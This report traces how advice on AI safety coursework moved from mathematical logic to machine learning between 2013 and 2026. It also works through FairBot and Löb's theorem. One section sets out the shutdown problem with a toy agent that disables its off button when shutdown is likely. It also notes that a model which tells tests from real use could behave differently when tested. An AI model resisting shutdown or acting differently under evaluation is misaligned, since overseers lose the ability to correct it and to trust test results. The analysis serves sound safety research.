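# How recommended coursework for AI safety research moved from mathematical logic to machine learning

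## Background: who gave the advice and what the subjects are

Technical AI safety is research into how to build AI systems that behave as people intend, and that people can still correct when they don't. Universities have been slow to teach it as a separate subject, so newcomers have relied on study guides, which a handful of organisations have published since 2013. These guides list courses and textbooks, and sometimes specific chapters.

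This report covers which courses and textbooks advisers recommended to newcomers to AI safety research, and how and why their advice changed between 2013 and 2026. The best-known guides of 2013 and 2014 centred on set theory, mathematical logic, computability and decision theory. A student who follows the advice of 2026 will learn to program in Python and train neural networks, and may never read a logic textbook.

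### The advisers

The early lists came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. MIRI did mathematical research and was looking for people who could contribute to it. Nate Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for students who wanted to become MIRI researchers and for professionals in other fields who wanted to catch up with the institute's work.

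80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, wrote for people who had not yet chosen an employer or a line of research. Jan Leike wrote its first study guide, *AI safety syllabus* (2016). He had a background in theory, and his doctoral thesis, from the same year, was on the mathematics of ideal agents. The organisation later published a longer career guide, *AI safety technical research*.

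The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is an academic research centre based at the University of California, Berkeley. It was founded in 2016, and its stated aim is to turn AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial and stay under human control (CHAI 2022). Its reading list, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, rates entries by priority from 1 (highest) to 5.

Training programmes came later, and they teach as well as advise. MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort (MATS, 2026). The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a four-to-five-week machine learning boot camp in London. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course that people take in small discussion groups.

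### The subjects

Set theory studies collections of objects and the axioms that govern how one may form them. Soares recommended it as a place to begin because mathematicians can state most of modern mathematics in its terms. A typical question is whether there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are. Given any numbered list of these reals, written as decimals, one can construct a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. Using only the digits 4 and 5 for the new decimal avoids numbers that can be written as two different decimals. The new number differs from every entry, so no list can include all the reals between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation.

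Mathematical logic treats proofs as objects of study. A proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, can't prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms. MIRI heavily used provability logic, the branch that studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

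Computability theory is the study of what a machine could work out if it had unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing showed, for instance, that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument uses Cantor's trick again. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the checker can't exist.

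Decision theory is about which option an agent should take, given what it believes and what it wants. The standard rule gives each action *a* a score, its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies these two numbers for every outcome and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as if it followed this rule.

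The rule is hard to apply when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. Soares gives the example of a toy universe, a small computer program containing an agent with three possible actions. Action One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium one and Three to a high one. The agent wrongly believes that Two leads to the high outcome, so it picks Two and gets the medium outcome. It seems obvious that Three would have been better, but the agent is a fixed piece of code that always outputs Two, so it is unclear what "if it had output Three" means. Soares wrote that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to evaluate that phrase, even given full knowledge of the program and unlimited computing power.

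Probability theory appears in both old and new guides. Suppose one in every thousand chatbot answers is harmful, and a filter flags 99% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, the filter flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers (99 of 1,098) are harmful. MIRI wanted something beyond this textbook material because standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows. In Soares's illustration, a real reasoner may know exactly how a complicated machine works but lack the time to deduce which chute a ball will come out of.

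Leike defines machine learning as the study of algorithms that learn to predict from data. For example, a program might use 10,000 emails that people have marked as spam or not spam to find a rule for sorting the next one correctly. The usual theory assumes that the next email comes from the same source as the first 10,000. This assumption matters for safety because a system in use will often encounter cases unlike those it learned from.

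Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The question that training has to settle is which way to move each weight, of which a large model has billions. The basic recipe measures the error L on some examples and changes every weight *w* by the rule

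*w* ← *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

where ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. Calculus supplies the rates and linear algebra describes the layers. The standing of linear algebra shows how far the advice moved: Soares filed it among extra tools that MIRI's active research did not require, while ARENA (2026), in a call for applicants, names it as part of the mathematics it looks for. A common first exercise, as 80,000 Hours describe it, is to build a small network that classifies handwritten characters.

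In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment it doesn't know, and its only feedback is a number, the reward, which it tries to maximize over time. For example, a player facing ten slot machines with unknown payouts has to decide how many coins to spend on finding the best machine and when to settle for the best one so far. Developers also use reinforcement learning to adjust language models, with a reward derived from people's judgements of the models' answers.

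### Proving and measuring

The recommended subjects depend on the kind of research they prepare students for. Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of how an ideal or reliable agent reasons and decides, however it is built. Empirical research tests claims about safety by running experiments on trained models. 80,000 Hours places most safety work on a spectrum between theory and experiment, and agent foundations is far toward the theoretical end.

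Comparing the two approaches on a single problem makes the difference clearer. MIRI worked on what Soares calls the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that switches off when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. In an example with invented numbers, an agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone presses the button first. The chance of a press is *q*, and disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. Its expected utility is 10 × (1 − *q*) if it leaves the button alone, and 9 if it disables the button. The agent therefore disables the button whenever *q* is above 0.1, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

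If the payoffs change so that the agent also gets 10 when someone shuts it down, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whatever *q* is. Disabling the button is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also gains nothing by pressing the button itself, though it would if shutdown were worth 12. This is a simple case of an approach called utility indifference.

That argument amounts to a small theorem, which holds for every agent that maximises expected utility with those payoffs, however clever the agent is. It doesn't show whether any existing system is such an agent, or how to give a system those payoffs. Soares warned that solving the indifference problem would still leave the shutdown problem open, because it is hard to specify what counts as shutting down without allowing perverse interpretations.

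An experimenter would start by testing a trained language model, without needing to know whether it has anything like a utility function. Suppose she gives the model 1,000 simulated tasks, announces a shutdown halfway through each, and counts how often the model interferes. If it never does, she can put an upper limit on the true rate of interference, *p*. The chance of seeing no interference in 1,000 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3% for tasks of the sort she used. The limit does not carry over to next year's model, and it fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each.

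The theorist in this example needs practice writing proofs, and the experimenter needs Python, statistics and enough deep learning to run the model and understand its failures. Most of the disagreement between the old and new guides reflects this difference, though the two kinds of work overlap. Theorists also look for properties that a practical learning algorithm could have, and by September 2016 MIRI had a machine learning agenda as well as its agent foundations agenda.

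### Chronology and evidence

MIRI published a list of 22 subjects in January 2013 (the 2013 list) and replaced it in November 2014 with Soares's guide (the 2014 guide). Leike's syllabus (the 2016 syllabus) followed in August 2016. It put machine learning first and listed formal logic among more remotely related areas. CHAI launched the same month and published its bibliography in December, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In March 2019 MIRI added a note to the 2014 guide saying that it had only lightly updated the text since 2015, and in June 2022 it added another note directing newcomers elsewhere. Training programmes had started by then. The first MATS cohort ran in the winter of 2021–22, and BlueDot Impact has taught since 2022. In April 2024 80,000 Hours marked the 2016 syllabus as out of date. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to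 6 November 2026.

The guides are the best available evidence of what advisers recommended, but they do not show whether readers studied it or did better research as a result. They also change over time. MIRI edited the 2014 guide in place, and its entry on statistics now refers to the 2016 machine learning agenda, so the current syllabus is more favorable to machine learning than the one a student saw in 2014.

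The guides are also not independent of one another. CHAI's bibliography seems to take some of its recommendations from the 2016 syllabus, since both recommend the same chapters of several textbooks and misspell the physicist David MacKay's name in the same way. Agreement between these two guides is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be. 80,000 Hours later recommended CHAI's bibliography to readers of the 2016 syllabus as the better list.

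Advisers also gave reasons for their recommendations, in the guides and elsewhere, and these are the most direct evidence of why the advice changed. But the advisers usually had a stake in what people studied. MIRI was recruiting for its own research programme, and BlueDot Impact present their course as part of a talent pipeline that introduces participants to employers. An adviser's sincere reasons can still be a poor guide for somebody who wants to do different work.

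Learners' accounts include details that the guides leave out, such as how long a textbook took or where the reader got stuck. But the people who write them are self-selected, and those who gave up early in a logic textbook seldom publish an essay about it. Learners also can't report from experience on a course of study they didn't take.

Surveys by the programmes cover more people but also have gaps. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received answers from 72 of them (46%). Of those who answered, 78% described their current work as AI alignment research or a job or internship in alignment or control. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% (if no non-respondents were in the field) to 90% (if all of them were). MATS warns that a later survey, with 123 respondents, was opt-in and leaned heavily towards engaged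 and successful alumni, and that what respondents credited to the programme is their subjective view.

Satisfaction scores are even weaker evidence of whether a course taught the right subjects. ARENA (2026) reported that the 29 in-person participants in its January–February round rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average. ARENA also selects participants through an application form, a coding assessment and an interview, so some of the alumni who now work in AI safety would probably have got there without the course.

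## The course lists of 2013 and 2014

MIRI's January 2013 course list included machine learning. It was much broader than the November 2014 list, which roughly amounted to "study logic".

### The 2013 list

In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), Louie Helm suggested university courses, online courses and textbooks in 22 subjects. Helm worked at MIRI, where "Friendliness" roughly meant whatever would make a very powerful AI good for people. He and a few interns picked the courses from the catalogues of four leading universities.

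Seven of the 22 subjects belong to logic and the foundations of mathematics: set theory, mathematical logic, computability and complexity, incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. Six are about computing (functional programming, efficient algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and automated program verification) and three are about probability. Two are general mathematics (discrete mathematics and linear algebra), and two are cognitive science and the psychology of biased judgement. The remaining two, in places 17 and 18, are machine learning and artificial intelligence. A few subjects could be classified differently, since category theory would fit equally well under general mathematics, but it is hard to classify them so that logic makes up much more than a third of the list.

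Helm left deep learning and decision theory out of the 22 and put them in a closing line of further things to look into, along with game theory and formal epistemology. The omission of decision theory is odd, because he also named it as one of the areas where the theory Friendliness needed didn't yet exist. A colleague said formal epistemology was left out because he and Helm couldn't find a standard course or textbook that they would strongly recommend. Nobody gave a reason for decision theory, though Helm's outside reading included a book that deals with it, *Good and Real*.

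Helm had first assumed that Friendliness was mostly a programming problem, but he came to think it was "mostly a math problem" because nobody had yet formalised and solved most of the theory behind self-reference, decision theory and general AI techniques. The colleague wrote that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that somebody would have to turn them into mathematics before anybody could solve them.

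One of his examples of this was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which uses a formula to answer a question that sounds philosophical, "How much does a message tell you?" The formula adds up −*p* × log₂ *p* over the possible messages, where *p* is the probability of each. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the result carries about 0.47 bits, because the listener could mostly have guessed it. MIRI hoped to do something similar for questions about reasoning and choice. The colleague wrote that it therefore wanted to hire great mathematicians rather than great programmers at that stage.

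A reader objected to the colleague's claim that the work would probably need "new fundamental math". The reader argued that existing mathematics seemed able to express most problems, and that the subject was still too confused for anyone to say what sort of mathematics would come out of it. The colleague withdrew the word "fundamental".

### Why so much logic

Most of Helm's reasons for recommending the logic courses concern self-modification. An AI that improves itself has to judge whether the rewritten version will still reason correctly, and that version is at least as strong a reasoner as the one judging it. Gödel's result that certain formal systems can't prove their own consistency is an obstacle to this. Helm wrote that a self-improving AI would need to side-step the incompleteness theorems, and he recommended the course on them as training for people who might find a way.

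Helm called mathematical logic essential for the same purpose. Metamathematics, which studies mathematical systems from the outside, seemed to him the obvious first step but definitely not the whole answer. About model theory, which studies which structures make a given set of axioms true, he only joked that when someone finally solves the problem, the person at the next desk will recognise the solution as a nice bit of model theory. He thought category theory might help people use tools from one branch of mathematics in another.

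These are hopes about where a solution might turn up. Helm had no solved case to point to, and he didn't pretend otherwise.

His reason for recommending set theory is different, and probably stronger, because it concerns a skill. Students learn to write axioms that capture an intuition, find their flaws, and repair them. The standard example is the early assumption that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Later axioms avoid this contradiction by letting a property only pick out members of an existing set. Someone who tries to define a notion like "safe" with axioms can expect to find and repair flaws several times.

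Some of the computing courses were also chosen for their use in proofs. Helm wanted students to learn functional programming, a style in which a function does nothing except turn inputs into an output. For example, a function that adds 1 always returns 6 when given 5. If it also changed a counter elsewhere in the program, it would affect everything that uses the counter, and software checking the program would have to track those effects. Helm hoped that people would write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages, so that a machine could help verify the code against its specification. He thought it unfortunate that most programmers stop at other languages, and one of his two examples was Python, which newcomers learn today.

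Other entries on Helm's list were meant to prepare people to eventually write a safe AI, as well as work out the theory of one. Helm expected the first true AIs to run on parallel hardware, and thought that anyone who programmed a whole AI would need to know how to design efficient algorithms.

Machine learning comes late in the order, after the mathematics, statistics and style of programming that Helm considered right. He thought the AI course would teach useful techniques but no general method, because the field had none, and that researchers would then have to go back to mathematics to build one. Four logic subjects follow the AI course and end the list.

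Seven of the 22 subjects have course numbers above 200, which Berkeley uses for graduate courses, and two of them are sequences of two courses each. Helm presumed that the list and its prerequisites came to more than a bachelor's degree. A reader put it at roughly a double major in mathematics and computer science. Helm also used the list to recruit, writing that MIRI rarely heard from anyone who knew most of the material and asking such people to get in touch.

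### What readers of 2013 wanted changed

One reader said the list lacked game theory, social choice and mechanism design, and called them crucial for an AI that deals with other agents or tries to combine people's preferences. Social choice theory covers, for instance, how the voting rule affects the result when voters disagree. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each option loses to another by two votes to one, so "do what the majority prefers" gives no answer. An AI instructed to follow human preferences would encounter this problem quite early.

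Another reader, who had studied computer science, proposed replacing one or more of the computing courses with cryptography. Cryptographers try to prove that a system is secure, which he thought was the closest existing work to proving that an AI is Friendly. He argued that students would see how far cryptographers had got after thousands of mathematician-years, and would get a sense of the limits of mathematical reasoning. He also doubted that researchers needed more than a cursory understanding of most of the computer science on the list. A different reader wrote that numerical analysis and parallel computing were out of place while the field was so far from programming anything.

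Some disagreements were more basic. One commenter wanted researchers to study what human values are and how the brain implements them, with help from psychologists and neuroscientists. Helm sympathised, but he had searched the course catalogues and found hardly anything in that area he was willing to recommend.

Richard Loosemore, who had published papers on AI motivation, rejected outright the advice to study mathematics. He thought no known way of controlling an AI through explicit goals stays stable once the goals become abstract enough for a general intelligence. He expected a workable motivation system to consist of a huge number of weak constraints, none of them decisive alone. Such a system might well be stable and friendly, but nobody would be able to prove it, so he considered mathematics of no use, "at least, not yet". If he was right about the design, most of the seven logic courses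 would prepare students for a proof that can't exist. He gave only an outline of his conclusion, though, and referred readers to his papers for the argument.

### The 2014 guide

Nate Soares studied from the list, reviewed its textbooks as he went, and credited it with starting him on the path to MIRI. In the discussion of his review of *Naive Set Theory*, he said he was somewhat surprised that the book never sets up a formal theory with explicit rules of inference, and another reader explained that this is what "naive" means in the title.

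By 2014 Soares no longer considered the list up to date. When somebody asked whether to take it seriously, he suggested a much shorter list: a short book on set theory, then a textbook on computability and logic by George Boolos, then four chapters of E. T. Jaynes on probability and two chapters of Chang and Keisler on model theory. These readings are more or less the core of the guide he later wrote. MIRI (2014) announced the guide on 6 November and promised to update it regularly as new lines of research opened up.

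Soares soon began revising the guide to match a new research agenda, as he mentions in *MIRI's technical agenda*. His guide on MIRI's site now includes machine learning among the basics. The original wording is still available in the copy he posted in November 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum, with a warning that he would not keep it current.

The basics in that version are set theory, computation and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models. A graphical model is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, and it saves a lot of arithmetic. Giving a probability for every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables takes over a million numbers, but 80 are enough if each variable depends directly on at most two others. Soares recommended four chapters of Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's standard textbook on these models and the first four chapters of Jaynes. He sent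 readers to Wikipedia for the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

After the basics come six research areas, and what a student has to learn depends on which one they choose:

- Corrigibility, which covers the shutdown problem, was so new that a paper or two would bring anybody up to date.
- Work on tiling agents, meaning agents that can rewrite themselves many times over without losing reliability, needed the two chapters on model theory, because MIRI's toy versions of such agents used first-order logic.
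- Logical uncertainty called for some extra probability theory, from four chapters of a textbook by William Feller.
- Decision theory had the longest reading list. It included provability logic (five chapters of a textbook, nine "if enthusiastic") and game theory, for which Soares passed on a recommendation of a book he hadn't read.
- Value learning, or how a system might learn what to value, came with a list of papers. Soares found it less approachable than many of the other problems, for all the public attention it got.
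- Naturalized induction asks how an agent should learn about a world that it is itself a part of. So little work existed that he listed one series of blog posts.

Soares explained the need for so much mathematics at the start. He wrote that even with unlimited computing power and a solid understanding of general intelligence, nobody would know how to specify a system that reliably does good. MIRI therefore looked for solutions that assume unlimited but finite computing power. It didn't think these solutions were practical, but hoped they would make the questions clearer. That assumption makes a good part of Helm's list unnecessary, since a course on making programs run fast, for example, is of little use when programs can take any amount of time.

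Nine of the 22 subjects no longer appear: machine learning, artificial intelligence, cognitive science, heuristics and biases, functional programming, efficient algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing and parallel computing. Linear algebra, discrete mathematics, category theory and program verification remain among the optional "other tools". The new list includes game theory, which a reader had requested, but still omits cryptography.

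A commenter noticed that the guide no longer listed any book on AI, and asked whether MIRI had changed its mind about these fields or simply wanted a different sort of guide. Soares answered that MIRI mostly wanted a different sort of guide. He thought Helm had collected whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI (FAI) research, before MIRI turned to the technical questions. Soares had listed only what a reader needed to follow the research then under way.

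| | 2013 list (Helm) | 2014 guide as first published (Soares) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, as Soares put it | "subjects that seem useful or somewhat relevant to FAI research" | "prerequisites that are directly necessary to learning and understanding our active technical research" |
| Logic and foundations | Seven subjects | Set theory and computability and logic as basics; model theory and provability logic for particular research areas; category theory and type theory optional |
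| Probability | Three subjects | Probability theory and graphical models as basics |
| Machine learning and AI | Two subjects | None |
| Computing | Six subjects | Program verification, optional |
| General mathematics | Discrete mathematics, linear algebra | The same two and topology, all optional |
| Mind and judgement | Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | None |
| Decision and game theory | Closing line only | A research area with its own reading |

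The turn to logic came in November 2014. Soares added provability logic but asked for less logic overall than Helm had. Logic became more prominent because he cut nearly every other subject, apart from probability, even more. Advisers who later added machine learning to their lists were partly restoring something he had removed.

Despite the cut, Soares saw some value in machine learning. For example, he said it was useful to know how Markov decision processes work, though nobody needed them to understand MIRI's active research. They are the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. He also kept graphical models, which are common in machine learning. Still, a student reading a guide from the best-known institute in the field could easily conclude that topics not needed for its current papers were not needed at all.

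### The argument over Shannon's chess machine

An anonymous commenter criticized the omission. He was trying to write a general AI in his spare time, called himself "MIRI's nightmare scenario", and said he found MIRI's work irrelevant to what he was doing. He argued that every real AI program makes simplifications so that it can run, and that if these break the assumptions behind a safety proof, the proof is useless for that program. In his view, safety theorists therefore have to know which simplifications engineers actually make, and the basics should include at least *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook.

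Soares replied with a comparison. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an algorithm that would play perfect chess, given enough time. It gives every final position a value, say +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, and then works backwards. A position where White is to move gets the highest value White can reach from it, and one where Black is to move gets the lowest. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between a draw and a loss, and will take the draw, so the move is worth 0. After the second, Black can choose between a win and a loss, so that move is worth −1, and White should play the first. The same method would solve all of chess, but there are too many positions to work through in practice.

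To see this, Soares said, Shannon had to know a lot of computer science, but he didn't need to know what the chess programs of his day could do or which rules of thumb they used. Getting from his algorithm to a program that beat Garry Kasparov took about another half a century, and engineers needed detailed knowledge of practical methods to do it. Soares compared MIRI's position to Shannon's in 1950. He expected knowledge of modern AI algorithms and their trade-offs to become crucial to safety research eventually, but said "we just aren't there yet."

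Shannon's paper only partly fits this account. He described perfect play and explained why no machine could manage it, but he also proposed a rough way of scoring positions, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five, so that a real machine could play without searching to the end of the game. He worked on the ideal and the practical version together, which is close to what Soares's critic was asking for.

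The critic compared research to a search problem. A program looking for a route of *k* steps, with *b* options at each step, may have to examine about *b*^*k* paths if it searches only from the start. If it searches from both ends and meets in the middle, it needs to examine only about 2 × *b*^(*k*/2). For ten options and six steps, that means 2,000 paths instead of a million. He said researchers should likewise work forward from theory and backward from designs that somebody could build. Buildable designs are a small part of all the designs a theorist can imagine, so a theorist who ignores practice may end up studying only designs that nobody could build.

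Soares answered that MIRI wasn't searching for a design yet because it was still trying to define "Friendly" formally, and without that definition a search would have no target. This is a fair reply to the search analogy, because a program can only search backwards from a specified goal. It doesn't fully answer the worry behind the analogy, which is that people who know too little about real systems might get the formal definition wrong.

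Kaj Sotala, another commenter, made that version of the argument, and more sympathetically. He wrote that even Shannon knew some facts about chess, such as that two players take turns moving pieces on a board. If Shannon had looked for one formal method for winning any game, including football, tag and twenty questions, he would probably have produced nothing useful. Sotala then imagined MIRI spending years on Friendliness within the framework of von Neumann and Morgenstern, while people in practical AI found that this framework was a bad way to think about decisions and discovered a better one. Theorists who missed the news would be wasting their time, and assuming unlimited computing power in their models wouldn't help. He claimed only that something like this could happen.

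Sotala's example was plausible by Soares's own estimate. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Soares put the chance that the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework would prove inadequate at about 15%. But he expected to discover any inadequacy through mathematics, for example by finding a formal definition of corrigibility and checking whether agents with utility functions could satisfy it.

He replied to Sotala that they disagreed about how the chess analogy applied. He agreed that a safety theorist has to know the rules of the game, but he took these to be computation, logic and the foundations of computer science, all of which the guide covered. In his view, textbooks on modern AI mostly contained tricks for getting good behaviour out of narrow systems, and he compared them to the assembly languages of the 1950s, which Shannon didn't need. His argument depends mostly on that comparison, and in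 2014 neither side could show whether it was right. It holds if a future powerful AI has little in common with the systems in the textbooks. But if such an AI develops from those systems, the way they learn is one of the rules of the game, and a theorist who doesn't know it is like Sotala's Shannon who has never seen a chessboard.

Soares conceded that MIRI's approach was not the only one, and he mentioned that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the textbook in dispute, was looking at problems closer to existing AI. MIRI had three full-time researchers and couldn't try everything. Soares also offered to add the textbook to the optional tools, and soon did.

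They also disagreed about timing, which mattered because Soares's advice was about what to learn first. His critic thought that a dangerous AI could be 5 to 20 years away, which would leave little time for a long theoretical stage followed by a practical one. Soares gave a 95% range of 5 to 150 years with a mean of about 50, but agreed that MIRI had to plan for 20 to 30, because a plan that failed if AI arrived early wouldn't be good enough. He didn't say how much of that time could go to theory before practical knowledge became crucial.

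## What the logic courses were for: a worked example

One short proof about a pair of computer programs uses material from several of the early courses. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. They developed the project at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, three months after Helm's list came out. Soares included their paper in the decision theory part of his guide.

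### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With simple numbers, the payoffs to player 1 are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 3 | 1 |

Player 2's payoffs mirror these. If player 2 cooperates with probability *p*, player 1 expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Courses in decision theory and game theory teach this calculation.

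The calculation assumes that *p* doesn't depend on what player 1 does. Suppose instead that player 2 cooperates with probability *r* if player 1 cooperates and *s* if player 1 defects. Player 1's expected payoff is then 2*r* from cooperating and 1 + 2*s* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *r* exceeds *s* by more than a half. Douglas Hofstadter argued that similar reasoners can expect to choose alike, which would create such a gap, but Barasz and colleagues note that this is controversial. The link is much easier to explain when the players are programs that read each other's code, because a programmer who submits a different program may get a different response.

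### Programs that know their own code

A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot is also "unexploitable", meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs a copy of its own code. This looks impossible, since a text that contained itself in full would have to be longer than itself. Computability theory gives a way around the problem, which also works in English:

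*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a similar trick can give any program access to its own code. The diagonal lemma is the matching result for formulas.

CliqueBot only recognises exact copies of itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

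### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms don't mention programs, but one can encode any program or proof as a number, much as a computer stores a file. Statements about programs and proofs then become statements about numbers. Gödel introduced this coding, and students learn it in mathematical logic courses.

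DefectBot always defects, so the statement "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot" is false. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, PA doesn't prove this one. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, and both programs get 1. More generally, FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so it is unexploitable.

FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code.

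### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 settles the question. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of P. The theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P has a proof in PA, then P is true". Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every P, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves it only when PA also proves P. For example, let P be "1 = 2". PA can refute P, so □P → P is equivalent to the claim that P has no proof, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 = 2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

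The proof of Löb's theorem also uses self-reference. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. If S has a proof, PA also proves the equivalent statement, "if S has a proof, then P".
2. If S has a proof, PA can check it, so PA proves "S has a proof".
3. Combining these, PA proves P. So if S has a proof, P has one too.
4. PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself. Since it also proves □P → P, it proves "if S has a proof, then P".
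5. This is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S. It therefore proves "S has a proof" and, using step 4, P.

Provability logic collects the rules for □ that this argument relies on, such as the rule that PA can check any actual proof.

### FairBot against itself

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. When FairBot faces itself, it looks for a proof of P and cooperates if there is one. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □P → P. Computability supplies the program that refers to itself, and logic supplies the way to describe it in arithmetic.
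2. By Löb's theorem, which belongs to provability logic, PA proves P.
3. A proof of P therefore exists, so both copies cooperate and get 2 each.

A game theory argument shows that neither programmer gains by submitting a different program. A program that defects against FairBot gets 1, because FairBot defects too, and a program that cooperates with it gets at most 2. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

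The copies cooperate because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects by default. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also study the reverse, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The same argument with the actions swapped shows that two CupodBots defect against each other if they search far enough, even though their rule may sound more generous.

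### Two FairBots with different code

The same method works for FairBots that different people have written. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

| Line | Reason | Course |
|---|---|---|
| (□A → B) and (□B → A) | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does | Computability |
| (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Follows from the line above | Logic |
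| □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part | Provability logic |
| □(A and B) → (A and B) | Combines the two lines above | Logic |
| A and B | Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P | Provability logic |

The proof doesn't depend on how either programmer wrote the code, so the programs could even be in different languages. It is still in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the self-cooperation argument again in an appendix.

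The derivation doesn't directly use set theory or probability, and a reader can follow it without a whole course in each of the other subjects. Seeing how to improve FairBot takes more training. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 in that game when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real flaw. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker.

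The improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This makes it defect against CooperateBot, but it has to search for the extra proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA has no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would show that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. Someone who hadn't studied incompleteness could easily make the mistake of having PrudentBot search for both proofs in PA, and it would then no longer cooperate with itself.

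Provability logic also gives a general method for working out what happens when two programs of this kind meet. Soares notes that the calculation takes only quadratic time, so doubling the size of the problem roughly quadruples the work. Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program that uses this method to check the paper's results.

### The obstacle to self-trust

MIRI also needed Löb's theorem to study how an AI could trust a rewritten version of itself, the problem that motivated much of Helm's list. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the wider topic Vingean reflection, the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. It argues that even extensive testing can't justify confidence in such agents without a formal understanding of why the agents should behave well.

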